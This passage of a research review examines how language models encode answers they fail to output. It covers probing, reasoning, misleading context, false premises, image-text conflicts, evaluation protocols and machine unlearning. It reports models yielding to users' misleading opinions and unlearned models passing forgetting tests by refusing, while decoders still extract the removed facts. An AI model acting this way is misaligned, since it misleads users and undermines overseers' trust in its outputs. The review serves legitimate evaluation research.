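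The gap between direct and explicit accuracy on grammar can narrow with little improvement in explicit accuracy. Across all 101 languages, tuning reduced the gap in the 27-billion-parameter model from 11.0 to 5.4 points, mostly because direct accuracy fell by 4.7 points. Explicit accuracy rose by only 0.9 points. In the tuned Gemma 4 31B, explicit accuracy was 6.2 points higher than direct accuracy. For languages with little web text, direct accuracy was too close to chance for much of a gap to appear.

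### Detecting an error without correcting it

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) took arithmetic problems of two to four steps, replaced one intermediate result with a wrong one, for example by adding 1 or multiplying by 10, and let the model continue. In models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, a probe distinguished altered from unaltered contexts with an AUC above 0.98. But the same probe had an AUC of only 0.47 to 0.53 when predicting which alterations would change the model's final answer from right to wrong.

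This is a gap between detecting an error and predicting its effect. The probe doesn't decode the right answer, so the result doesn't show that the model encoded it but failed to give it. The result may not even show that the model checked the arithmetic. In Qwen2.5-3B, a probe on the average of the prompt's token embeddings, taken before the first layer, reached an AUC of about 0.91, so much of the signal must come from the numbers and words themselves. Probes did generalise to error types they weren't trained on, with AUCs above 0.91, but different errors can share surface cues such as unusually large numbers.

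Removing the error didn't help much either. Having the model regenerate the altered step reduced how often the probe detected an error, from 96–100% of the time to 32–39%. But in Qwen2.5-3B, this corrected 21 wrong final answers and made 16 correct ones wrong.

### Why the figures can't be pooled

| Study | Counted as known or detected | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues | A probe ranks right answers above wrong ones | Best ranking from output probabilities | K higher by 40% on average |
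| Calderon and colleagues | Success on one of two tasks with context | Success on all four questions without it | 25–33% of facts not directly recalled by the strongest models |
| Tao and colleagues | Part of the answer is among the top five tokens | Part of the answer is in the top token | 57.9% and 17.2% in Llama 3 8B |
| Chen and Jumelet | Higher probability for the grammatical sentence | Picking that sentence when asked | 3.8 points apart in the tuned Gemma 3 27B, best-resourced languages |
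| Goel and colleagues | A probe detects an altered step | The same probe predicts a spoiled answer | AUC above 0.98 and about 0.5 |

These results measure different things and have different denominators, so averaging them would be meaningless. Even a single question can give several results. For the Volvo B58, Gemma's most probable answer is wrong, so its accuracy is zero, while K is 3/8, 5/8 or 1 depending on the scoring method. "Volvo" is the second most probable answer, so a measure like Hits@2 would probably count the question as a success.

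The behavioural studies can't show suppression either. When a model completes a sentence about Oasis but can't answer a question about it, the attention heads may have failed to retrieve the fact, or they may have retrieved it and a late layer then lowered the right answer's score. The outputs would look the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires removing or patching components, as in the counting experiments.

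### What written reasoning does

Writing out reasoning before the answer often helps models recall facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that it raised accuracy on trivia questions from 45.2% to 60.1% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 41.4% to 55.1% for Olmo 3 7B. In the reasoning-trained models that Calderon and colleagues tested, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts the models could reproduce but not directly recall. By reasoning, a model might retrieve a stored fact, recalibrate the scores of answers that were already likely, or compute an answer it did not have before.

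The gains from reasoning on letter counting and the logic questions could plausibly come from new computation. In letter counting, for example, a model can spell out a word and count the letters. But a question about where a band first played leaves little to work out. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on factual questions, most of which needed only one fact. They found no evidence that reasoning helped more on complex questions than on simple ones.

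Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, can help test whether reasoning only promotes answers that were already likely. Suppose reasoning raises the probability of a correct answer from 20% to 60%. This helps a model that has one attempt, but a model with 100 attempts would almost certainly have found the answer without reasoning. If reasoning instead raises it from 0.1% to 5%, pass@100 goes from about 10% to 99%. In the experiments, the advantage of reasoning persisted and often grew with more attempts, so reasoning must also make some very unlikely correct answers much more likely. This counts against simple recalibration, though a large enough change in the scores could have the same effect.

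Part of the benefit of reasoning doesn't depend on what the model writes. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set built from templates. Elsewhere in the paper, ordinary reasoning scores 27.9% and 56.9%. If those figures are comparable, the meaningless text produced at least three quarters of the gain in single-answer accuracy. Some of that gain may come from switching the model into the mode it was trained to use, but writing the phrase only once helped less than repeating it, so the extra computation also helps.

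The content of the reasoning matters more when the model gets many attempts. The researchers extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed statements that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain in pass@k from reasoning and worked better than filler of similar length. For example, Gemini failed to name the tenth king of Nepal when asked directly but succeeded when given facts about the first nine. The written facts seem to cue the model to recall the missing one.

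Calderon and colleagues also favour retrieval, because reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of reproducible facts but at most 20% of the others. That comparison isn't decisive, because the model may have missed only one of the four questions about a reproducible fact, so a small improvement of any kind could make the fact count as known. A better test would probe for the answer before the reasoning begins. If reasoning mainly retrieves what the model already encodes, it should help most on the questions where the probe succeeds.

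*The Knowing-Saying Gap* found that reasoning had the opposite effect. Switching on Qwen3-4B's thinking mode reduced its accuracy from 27.9% to 1.2% on problems with an altered step, while the probe detected the alterations as well as before. But accuracy also fell on unaltered problems, from 29.1% to 12.8%, and the responses to altered problems averaged only 89.5 tokens. Something other than the altered step must have been disrupting the answers, perhaps a limit on their length, so the comparison is weak evidence that reasoning makes models worse at using what they encode. Goel and colleagues treat it mainly as evidence that the error remains detectable when performance declines.

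### Costs and remaining failures

A model generates reasoning one token at a time, so longer reasoning adds more delay. GPT-OSS-20B wrote an average of 94 tokens in Ma and Hewitt's tests. At an assumed 50 tokens per second, that adds about two seconds, and 2,000 tokens would add 40 seconds. More text doesn't always help. Gemini's performance on SimpleQA-Verified improved with up to 2,048 tokens of meaningless filler, then declined with more.

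Much of this reasoning brings no benefit. In the strongest models that Calderon and colleagues tested, only 10% to 20% of facts were accessible only through reasoning, and most of the others didn't need it. A system could save time by reasoning only when direct recall would fail, but it would first have to predict when that would happen.

Reasoning can also introduce errors. In *Thinking to Recall*, the final answer on SimpleQA-Verified was correct 41.4% of the time when all the checked facts in the reasoning were true, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. Question difficulty explains part of this gap, but a smaller gap remained between responses to the same question. Keeping only responses with correct facts would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%. However, the researchers used web search to check those facts, and a system with web search could look up the answer directly.

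Even with reasoning, models fail to recall some facts. Reasoning narrowed the gap between Gemini 3 Pro's recall of popular and rare facts from 21.4 points to 12.5, but didn't close it. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the smallest model Ma and Hewitt tested, gained only a point on trivia questions. Ma and Hewitt also trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason better about facts by rewarding correct answers. Its accuracy on trivia questions rose by another 9.9 points to 70.0%, but on SimpleQA it rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. They didn't test whether the model encoded the answers it missed, so it may lack that knowledge or be unable to recall it even with reasoning.

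## When wording, framing or conflicting inputs override encoded information

Changing a prompt can make a model answer wrongly without changing the right answer. Putting commas between ten apples in a prompt changed some models' counts, and rewording a yes-no question moved the threshold at which small models switch answers. Misleading examples, routine task instructions and text that contradicts an image can also cause wrong answers. The model often answers correctly without the interfering text, so it can produce the answer. But when that text is present, the model may never compute the answer, so its activations may not encode it.

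### Misleading examples

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models up to 40 labelled examples before each question. In the misleading prompts, all the labels were consistently wrong, with every positive film review labelled negative and every negative one positive, for example. They tested 11 models with 410 million to 20 billion parameters on 14 classification datasets. GPT-J (6 billion parameters) averaged 65.5% accuracy with correct labels and 37.4% with wrong ones. A misplaced threshold is unlikely to explain the gap, because they adjusted for each label's usual probability before scoring.

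Through the logit lens, GPT-J's accuracy was similar for both kinds of prompt until about layer 13. After that, it rose with right labels and fell with wrong ones. The researchers then zeroed parts of the network after layer 16:

| Removed after layer 16 | Accuracy, wrong labels | Accuracy, right labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Attention heads and MLPs | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| Attention heads only | 47.6% | 64.5% |
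| MLPs only | 38.0% | 65.8% |

Late attention heads account for nearly all of the recovery, whereas the counting studies attribute the errors to late MLPs. But only 10 of the 28 lost points are recovered, and removing the late layers of the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX gained less than a point.

To find the attention heads responsible, Halawi and colleagues looked for those that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the question. Using only a toy dataset, they chose the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total. Removing them narrowed the accuracy gap between prompts with right and wrong labels by an average of 38.9% on the other 14 datasets, and reduced accuracy only slightly when the labels were right. Removing five random heads had little effect.

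Following the wrong labels may not be an error, because forty consistently swapped labels could define a new task in which the swapped label is the right answer. Jiao, Wang and Hu avoid most of this ambiguity in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) by corrupting only one example. In one of their tasks, a model must work out which arithmetic operation the examples use, and one example uses a different operation from the rest. The corrupted example lowered accuracy by an average of 16 points across four models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. When it made Qwen3-4B switch to a wrong answer, the new answer followed that example's rule 81% of the time.

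Probes found both rules in the early and middle layers. In a late layer, the corrupted example lowered the right rule's lens probability from 0.53 to 0.39 and raised the wrong rule's from 0 to 0.22. Masking a few heads improved performance by more than 10%. These results support Halawi and colleagues' finding that some late heads weaken the right answer. They don't reproduce their finding that intermediate layers are more accurate than the last, because the lens gave neither rule much probability until late in the network. Some of the harmful heads were in early and middle layers, and masking those made the late heads favour the wrong rule less. The late heads' preference for the wrong rule may therefore come partly from earlier layers. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) describes a similar loss when the extra text is merely irrelevant, with some heads shifting attention from the question to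 that text and contributing less to the right answer.

Larger models don't reliably resist misleading examples. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models examples of 700 pseudoscientific theories, along with cues, for instance that the theory was only someone's personal view. They counted how often a model chose the real answer over the one the theory implied. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 55% of the time, and five other recent models did so between 14% and 45% of the time. In the Qwen3 models without instruction tuning, the rate fell from 27.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 24.1% at 14 billion, although the larger model was much better at learning from valid examples.

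These scores don't show that the models encoded the real answer while giving the other one. The researchers looked for a mechanism only in Qwen3-4B, where they reset 50 late MLP neurons to the values they had without the examples. This moved the margin toward the real answer by 0.07, enough to change an answer only in a near tie. To fix the problem, they propose training models on both examples that apply to the question and examples that don't. This training raised accuracy on the real answers by 9.2% on average and also improved learning from valid examples.

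### False claims in routine requests

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, studied false claims inside ordinary requests. When they asked DeepSeek-V3.2 about the features of Tesla's Model S at its launch in 2008, the model pointed out that the car launched in 2012. When they presented the question as part of a literature review, asked for LaTeX, and told the model to keep to the outline, it described a debut in 2008. The benchmark contains 300 false premises. Models accepted between 19% (Qwen3.5-Plus) and 90% (GPT-5.1) of the premises they had corrected in isolation when those premises appeared in a task request.

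A premise counts toward these rates if the model accepted it in *any* of up to ten versions of the request. A model with a 20% chance of accepting a premise on each attempt has an 89% chance of accepting it at least once in ten independent attempts. In a separate test that combined the same kinds of instruction, GPT-5.1 accepted 30% of the premises, compared with 90% under the ten-attempt rule, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 4%, compared with 31%. Some requests also discouraged corrections, for instance by telling the model that it need not add disclaimers, so a model that left out a correction may have been following the instruction.

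Chen and colleagues argue that Qwen3.5-9B detects the error in a false claim even when it accepts the claim. They compared 134 pairs of prompts in which the model corrected a claim presented alone but accepted the same claim in a task request. The activations at the claim's tokens had a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the two conditions at every layer. The claim's perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicted its tokens, was also similar across conditions, with a correlation of 0.96.

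Neither result shows that the model detected an error. The claim consists of the same tokens in both prompts, so its activations should be similar whether or not they encode its falsity. Instructions that come after the claim can't affect those activations, because tokens can't attend to later ones. Cosine similarity can also miss a small but decisive difference. Suppose the second number in an activation vector is positive for false claims and negative for true ones. The vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) then represent a false claim and a true one, yet their cosine similarity is 0.9998.

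The perplexity result is no stronger. A claim full of rare names is hard to predict in any context, so the correlation would probably be high for true claims too. A high correlation also doesn't mean that perplexity stayed the same, since halving every value in one condition would leave the correlation unchanged. A better test would be to train a probe to separate matched true and false claims in isolation, such as launches in 2012 and 2008, and then apply it to the task requests.

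The researchers also measured attention from the last token of the prompt to the claim. In layers 3 to 11, this attention was about 0.6 times as high when the claim was in a task request as when it was presented in isolation. In layers 19 to 27, it was 2 to 2.3 times as high. They infer that the model accepts the claim in the middle layers, before attention returns to it.

The early drop is more convincing than the late rise, which longer requests could produce without any extra attention to the claim. The researchers measured attention relative to an even spread over the whole prompt, which amounts to multiplying it by the prompt's length. If each token of the claim receives 1% of the attention in both a 40-token and an 80-token prompt, its score doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. The last-token activations for the two kinds of prompt also separated most clearly in the middle layers, but the prompts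 contain different instructions, so the activations could separate even if the model hadn't settled on an answer.

Chen and colleagues tested two repairs. *Correction Direction Steering* (CDS) averages the difference between the last-token activations of isolated and task prompts over 30 separate pairs, then adds this direction at layer 11 each time the model generates a token. *Dynamic Payload Amplification* (DPA) needs no calibration pairs. It finds the tokens whose attention rises most between early and late layers, averages their last-layer activations and adds the result to the activation that produces the next token. Only the final normalisation and the unembedding follow, so DPA roughly adds a fixed bias to the token scores for each prompt and can't make earlier layers process the claim again.

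The table shows the percentage of the 134 claims that each model corrected, and its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test.

| | Qwen3.5-9B, corrected | Qwen3.5-9B, MMLU-Pro | Llama 3.1 8B, corrected | Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.0 | 77.6 | 39.6 | 21.4 |
| Instruction to check facts | 20.5 | 78.9 | 38.1 | 20.6 |
| CDS | 58.2 | 61.0 | 53.7 | 34.0 |
| DPA | 32.8 | 86.7 | 50.0 | 28.8 |

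Qwen starts at zero because the researchers chose claims that it had failed to correct. They also counted partial doubt as a correction for Qwen but not for Llama. On 20 prompts, the model still corrected 50% of the claims with CDS, compared with 10% with a random direction of the same size, so simply disturbing the model does not explain most of the effect.

Both repairs add at most about 2% to the running time, but CDS lowers Qwen's MMLU-Pro score by almost 17 points. DPA's gain on that test may not be real, because the score covers only 233 questions and leaves out answers that hit the length limit. A repair that made the model hit that limit on hard questions would seem to improve its accuracy. More importantly, every premise in the correction test was false, so the test didn't measure how often a repaired model would "correct" a true one.

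### Opinions and peer pressure

When a user's opinion changes the answer, the override may begin before the model has retrieved an answer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) copies activations from a run without an opinion into a run with a misleading one. Copying began to restore the right answer at about layer 12, but the model retrieved its answer only from layer 17 on. The late layers may therefore retrieve the wrong answer from the start rather than override a right one. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) patches activations in both directions, to remove the effect of an opinion and to induce it. The same test would help establish whether the middle layers in Chen and colleagues' study determine the response.

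Probes may also stop recovering the right answer when inputs conflict. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) trained probes on ordinary multiple-choice questions and applied them to prompts in which a "jury" of other agents backed a wrong answer. When the jury's verdict appeared as tool output, the model chose the jury's answer on over 99% of questions, and the last-layer probe picked the right answer only 0.5% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. A probe at that layer may be detecting the answer the model is about to give. The right answer could still be encoded elsewhere in the model, but a study would have to find it before describing the failure as an encoding-use gap.

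### Text that contradicts an image

Multimodal models, which take images as well as text, often follow the text when the two conflict. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong*, showed LLaVA-1.6 an image of a yellow banana with text describing it as brown. In the logit lens predictions, "yellow" ranked first by layers 19 to 21, but it then fell to about tenth and the model answered "brown".

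The researchers wrote two descriptions for each of 5,969 questions about images, one accurate and one with a single false claim. They traced the log of the probability ratio between the image's answer and the text's answer, which equals the margin read through the logit lens. When LLaVA-1.6 followed the false text, the average margin favored the image's answer in the early and middle layers and the text's answer in the late ones. They then compared the average margin before and after the sharpest change in each run. It moved toward the text in 85% of the failures and toward the image in 89% of the correct answers to conflicting prompts.

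As with the letter counts, some of this pattern is inevitable because the researchers grouped the runs by their final answer. The positive margins in earlier layers are more informative, but they may not come from the image. Bananas are usually yellow, so the model could favour "yellow" without seeing one. Running the same prompts with a blank image would test this. The researchers tried to exclude failures of perception by keeping only questions that the model always answered correctly when given the accurate description. But that description supports the right answer in words, so a model could answer correctly without using the image.

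*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) provides better evidence against the stereotype explanation, because its images contradict what would be expected from language alone. In most of the selected examples, the true count scored higher than the expected one in an intermediate layer, but the expected count scored higher again in the late layers. Replacing the last five layers with those of a fine-tuned model corrected some answers, but others required replacing the last 20.

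To repair the failures, Li, Cheng and colleagues propose *Conflict-Aware Layer Reference Decoding* (CALRD), which mixes an intermediate layer's logits into the final ones. It picks the layer where the lens predictions change most sharply and takes that layer's top token. If *p* is the token's probability there and *q* its probability at the end, the weight of the intermediate layer is

λ = p × (1 − q/p), or zero if q is larger than p

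new logits = (1 − λ) × final logits + λ × intermediate logits

For example, suppose "yellow" leads "brown" by 2 in the intermediate layer and trails by 2 at the end, and no other token matters. Then *p* is 0.88, *q* is 0.12 and λ is 0.76. The new margin is 0.24 × (−2) + 0.76 × 2, or about +1, so the model answers "yellow".

CALRD doesn't check which answer came from the image. If an intermediate layer were confidently wrong and later layers corrected it, the same formula would restore the error. The table gives accuracy for five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

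| | Accurate text | Misleading text | Misleading text with CALRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 50.7% | 39.6% | 44.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 38.7% | 36.2% | 41.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 54.9% | 42.4% | 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 81.2% | 65.6% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 91.3% | 75.6% | 77.4% |

In Qwen3-VL, the strongest of these models, CALRD recovers only 1.8 of the 15.7 points lost. LLaVA-1.5 does better on misleading text with CALRD than on accurate text without it, so at least some of its gain must come from something other than resolving the conflict. On a second benchmark of yes-no questions, the gains reach 9.4 points. CALRD slows generation by about 8%. Using the same layer for every question reduces LLaVA-1.6's accuracy from 49.5% to 45.9%, which suggests that the layer where the override happens varies between questions.

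Some conflicts may arise from weak visual information. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), models stopped correcting a wrong count in the prompt as the number of objects in the image increased. In other cases, the information is clearly available. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) reports that models transcribed text from an image almost perfectly but used it differently than when the same text was typed.

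The length of the answer options can affect which one a model chooses. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) examined 200 questions whose correct option was shorter than the three wrong ones. In the 72% of cases that ended in length-biased errors, late layers lowered the correct option's probability to 0.10 and raised each wrong option's to 0.31. All four probabilities started near 0.25, which is chance level, so these figures alone don't show that earlier layers had identified the right answer.

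Changing the order of the inputs repairs this without access to activations. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) has the model describe the image before it receives the text. A version that let the text leak into the process did worse in five of six models. In the same study, a reasoning model did better than its non-reasoning counterpart in several cases, but reasoning alone didn't resolve the conflict.

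### Whether a repair works on other triggers

Removing heads, steering activations and mixing in earlier logits each corrected some answers without adding facts to the model. Some of these failures therefore probably come from how the model selects among the information it already has. Better selection could make a model more robust without new knowledge, but a fix for one kind of interference may not help with another.

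The studies mostly tested transfer within one kind of interference. Halawi and colleagues' five heads affected 14 datasets not used to choose them, but when only half the examples were wrong, removing the heads closed 15% of the gap on average and widened it on some datasets. CDS corrected 61% of claims with a wrong detail and 55% of claims about invented events, while DPA corrected 43% and 15%. Li, Cheng and colleagues also tested CALRD without deliberate conflicts, and it improved the detection of objects in images in all five models and usually reduced invented objects in captions.

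Tests of two older methods provide some evidence on whether a fix for one kind of failure works on another. Chen and colleagues applied the steering method from *Inference-Time Intervention*, with directions learned from TruthfulQA, to false claims in task requests. The share of claims corrected rose from 0% to 12.7% in Qwen but fell from 39.6% to 20.1% in Llama. With DoLa, a decoding method that favours tokens whose scores rise between early and late layers, Qwen corrected 34.3% of the false claims. Li, Cheng and colleagues tested DoLa on text that contradicted an image and found that it lowered InstructBLIP's accuracy from 39.6% to 32.7% but raised LLaVA-1.5's from 36.2% to 40.1%. DoLa amplifies the contribution of late layers, so it could easily lower accuracy if those layers sometimes override the right answer.

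None of these studies tested CDS, DPA or CALRD on misleading examples, or removed the attention heads that Halawi and colleagues identified to counter false claims in task requests. Without such tests, we only have evidence that a successful repair works against the interference it was built for. The tests should also include prompts with accurate examples, claims and descriptions, because a model that ignores all context would pass every test in which the context is wrong.

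## What evaluations should measure and report

A correct answer in a model's activations shouldn't raise the model's score when its output is wrong. Whether that answer matters in other ways depends on the evaluation's purpose. An evaluation of reliability should score only outputs, in the form users receive them. To find out why a model fails, researchers need both outputs and internal measurements. A hazard assessment has to allow for information that the model doesn't express now but might after a change of prompt or further training.

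### The case against measuring internals

Users act on a model's outputs, so if it answers 30% of questions wrongly, they don't benefit from any right answers that a classifier could have found in its activations. A developer who counted encoded answers as successes could also report a better score without improving what users see.

Internal measurements require researchers to make more choices, such as the layer, the token position, the classifier and the rule for grading answers. Trying 30 layers at two positions gives 60 chances of a good score. The grading rule can matter as much. In the free-text test by Villuri and colleagues, replacing keyword matching with language-model judges cut the share of conclusions graded correct from 15.7% to 5.5%.

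Comparisons between probes and outputs can also be unfair. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) asked four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge whether each request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or reasoning, and whether it changes anything in the world. Probes got all three labels right for 92.5% to 94.8% of requests, while the models' own classifications were right for 54% to 69%.

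The probes were trained on 1,600 labelled examples, while the models were given only a description of the categories and four examples. A classifier that used only the words and letters of the requests, trained on the same 1,600 examples, scored 86%. Llama 3.1 8B scored 68% when it classified the requests itself, and its probe scored 94%. The text classifier therefore beat the model by 18 points, compared with 26 for the probe. Most of the probe's advantage could therefore come from the extra training examples, from which it also learned the researchers' labelling conventions. For example, "find a hotel" counts as a request that changes nothing, even if the user intends to book one.

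The activations seem to contain more than the surface of the text. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes scored 58% to 62% and the text classifiers 36% to 39%. Choo and colleagues report the models' own classifications only for the main test, so it is unclear whether the gap between probe and output also exists on the misleading requests. They acknowledge that other prompts might close the gap and that they didn't test whether the models use the information in their activations to choose tools.

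### The case for measuring them

Evaluations should measure more than the output, mainly because models with the same score may need different fixes, depending on whether the threshold is misplaced, the readout is misaligned or no answer can be decoded.

Accuracy also mixes a model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones with the effects of threshold and format. Across 18 combinations of wording, labels and option order, the accuracy of Phi-3.5-mini ranged from 87% to 92%, while the AUC of its margin stayed between 0.954 and 0.968. For Qwen3-4B, fitting a threshold for each combination reduced the standard deviation of accuracy from 10.7 points to 2.2. An evaluator who tried only one prompt could easily mistake a difference in thresholds for a difference in ability.

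Format errors have a similar effect. Qwen3-8B was right on 84.8% of the logic questions in free response, but on 93.7% of those it answered with a readable YES or NO. The second figure helps a developer, who can restrict the output to the two allowed words, but it shouldn't replace the first, because users get the unreadable responses too.

Some of these points don't require access to activations. Villuri and colleagues recommend reporting the AUC of the margin and the accuracy with a fitted threshold wherever token probabilities are available.

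### A protocol in order of access

An evaluator can start with measurements that need only outputs and go further if the purpose requires it.

| Step | Access needed | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test the deployed format | Outputs | Accuracy with unreadable responses counted as errors, and the errors for each answer separately |
| 2. Test several other formats | Outputs | The range of accuracy over wordings, answer labels and option orders |
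| 3. Separate ranking from threshold | Token probabilities | AUC of the margin, and accuracy with a threshold fitted on other questions |
| 4. Probe with controls | Weights | Layer and position, results on new question types and on the model's errors, and scores of control probes and text-only predictors |
| 5. Check for causal effects | Weights | Change in margins and answers compared with a random change of equal size, including right answers that become wrong |
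| 6. Retest after any change | Same as for the steps repeated | What changed, and which steps the evaluator repeated |

A reliability claim needs the first two steps. It also needs the last step whenever the model, its prompt or its decoding rule changes. Accuracy with a fitted threshold only shows what a repair could achieve until the developer deploys that threshold. After that, it is the output accuracy and belongs in step 1.

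Step 3 works for questions with a fixed set of short answers. The evaluator has to set the threshold using questions outside the test set, preferably of different types. For free text, the evaluator has to rely on repeated samples or ask the model to judge candidate answers. When only outputs are available, another substitute is to test whether the model can complete a fact it fails to recall.

The evaluator should choose the layer, position and grading rule for the probe in step 4 before seeing the test results. Any claim that the model uses the information requires step 5. An evaluator without access to the weights can still report how much accuracy varies across formats, but can't conclude from outputs alone that the activations lack an answer.

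### Two models with the same accuracy

Models with the same accuracy can get different results from these steps. In an invented example, two models answer 1,000 yes-no questions, 500 of which have the right answer yes, and each model gets 700 right. The best accuracies are calculated from the invented AUCs, using the bell-curve formula applied earlier to Qwen3-0.6B.

| Measurement | Model A | Model B | What the results support |
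|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the deployed format | 70% | 70% | Equal reliability on this balanced test |
| YES answers where yes is right | 497 of 500 | 350 of 500 | A rarely misses a yes |
| YES answers where no is right | 297 of 500 | 150 of 500 | A says YES far too often |
| Accuracy in three other formats | 52%, 79%, 87% | 68%, 70%, 71% | A depends heavily on format |
| AUC of the margin | 0.95 | 0.77 | A ranks the questions much better |
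| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 88% | 70% | A new threshold would repair most of A's errors and none of B's |
| AUC of the probe | 0.96 | 0.78 | The probe adds little to either margin |
| AUC of a text-only predictor | 0.62 | 0.62 | Surface cues explain only part of the probe results |
| Margin AUC after erasing the probe's direction | 0.60 | 0.58 | Both margins depend on something in that direction |
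| Margin AUC after erasing a random direction | 0.95 | 0.77 | Erasing any direction at all doesn't have this effect |

Neither model's reliability score should be higher than 70%. With 1,000 questions, the sampling error is about plus or minus three points, so a one-point difference between the models could easily be due to chance.

Even so, the two models could perform very differently in use. Suppose the right answer is yes for only 10% of users' questions, and the models otherwise behave as they did in the test. Then their accuracies are

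A: 0.1 × 497/500 + 0.9 × 203/500 = 46%

B: 0.1 × 350/500 + 0.9 × 350/500 = 70%

The evaluator can find this out from outputs alone, so step 1 includes reporting the errors on each answer separately. The threshold that gives Model A 88% on the balanced test would also need refitting.

Model A needs a new threshold, while Model B probably needs more training, more reasoning or an outside tool. If Model B's probe had reached 0.95 with the same margin, the evaluator would instead suspect a misaligned readout and try a repair that changes the activations or the weights. Even the erasure results couldn't show whether either model uses the right answer itself or something correlated with it.

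A hazard assessment should treat Model A as capable of scoring at least 88%, because changing one number or the prompt is enough to reach that score. For Model B, 71% is the highest score any of these methods found, but it isn't an upper limit, because a linear probe can miss information and further training could add some.

### Knowledge that is meant to stay unexpressed

Developers sometimes want a model to have an encoding-use gap, for example so that it does not reveal personal data, copyrighted text or hazardous technical knowledge that it picked up in training. Methods for removing such information after training are called *machine unlearning*. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that the term should apply only when the model is approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without the data. Many tests instead check whether the model still gives the answer it was meant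 to forget, so a model can pass them by refusing every question about the topic.

Lower scores aren't always better by the retraining standard. A model that never saw an article may still guess some of its content from general knowledge, so a model that scores zero may differ more from the retrained model than one with a slightly higher score. Yoon and colleagues note that TOFU, a common benchmark, was designed for comparison with a retrained model. Its questions are about fictitious authors, so researchers can train a model that has certainly never seen the facts. Several later studies used the questions without that comparison.

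Whether a model appears to have forgotten a fact can depend on the language of the question. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, translated the TOFU benchmark into four other languages and removed facts from Llama 3 in one language at a time. They counted removal as successful if a statistical test found no clear difference (p above 0.1) between the unlearned model and a model that never saw the facts. After removal in English, Llama 3 passed in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed in Hindi written in its own script.

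Lizzo and Heck take the failure to mean that the information remains accessible in Hindi, but the test detects any difference from the reference model, including damage. In their English comparison, one method reduced Llama 3's general performance to zero and still failed the test, with a p-value of about 10⁻²². That model could hardly have been giving accurate answers about the authors. To show that the facts were still accessible in Hindi, the researchers would need evidence that the tested model favours the right answers more than the reference model does.

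In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) looked in models' activations for information that unlearning was meant to remove. They trained a separate decoder for each layer on 80% of the questions and answers, then had it generate answers to the remaining 20% of the questions. One question, drawn from a set of news articles, was what year a friend hosted Elton John's stag party. Three unlearned models answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but decoders reading their layer 28 activations all gave the right year, 2005. More generally, the models' outputs reproduced almost none of the articles' text, while decoders recovered a substantial amount from several layers.

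Their mathematical argument for why this can happen extends the case of the toy network's third number. Suppose that moving the activations one unit along some direction changes no logit by more than ε, apart from a shift common to all tokens. Then, under the assumptions of their model,

information in the next token ≤ ε² × variance of the signal along that direction

If ε is zero, the output reveals nothing about the signal, however clearly the activations encode it. Output tests can therefore miss information, but decoders are needed to test whether an unlearned model has retained any. A decoder can also give the right answer by guessing, particularly when the answer is a recent year. Reisizadeh and colleagues describe no comparison with decoders trained on a model that had never seen the articles, so the amount of retained information is uncertain.

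Evaluations of unlearning can also test whether the removed information returns after retraining. In one experiment, retraining an unlearned model for 75 steps on a small part of the removed material raised its score for reproducing the articles from 0.3 to 41.5, compared with 56.3 before unlearning. With another unlearning method, the score rose from 13.9 to 78.9. Since that is higher than before unlearning, the retraining must have taught the model some of the text, and it may have done so in the first case too. Running the same 75 steps on a model that never saw the articles would show how much of the increase comes from learning the text anew rather than recovering it.

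Repeated sampling avoids this problem because it doesn't change the model. The method that scored 0.3 scored 90.9 when 64 sampled answers were allowed to questions about the articles, close to the original model's 96.4. Some of this could again be guessing, since 64 guesses at a year will often include the right one. Still, a single most probable answer is weak evidence that information is gone, and an evaluator can get stronger evidence from outputs alone.

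Which tests matter depends on what access people have to the model. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues that output measures remain useful for detecting leaks through outputs but shouldn't be the only sign of success when the aim is to remove the data's influence. If outsiders can only send prompts, the evaluator should vary wording and language, draw many samples and deliberately try to extract the information. If the weights are public, anyone can train a decoder or retrain the model, so the evaluator should test that too. A decoder may still find information that the model itself can't use. *Association Restoration Test* (2026) also makes this distinction for classifiers.

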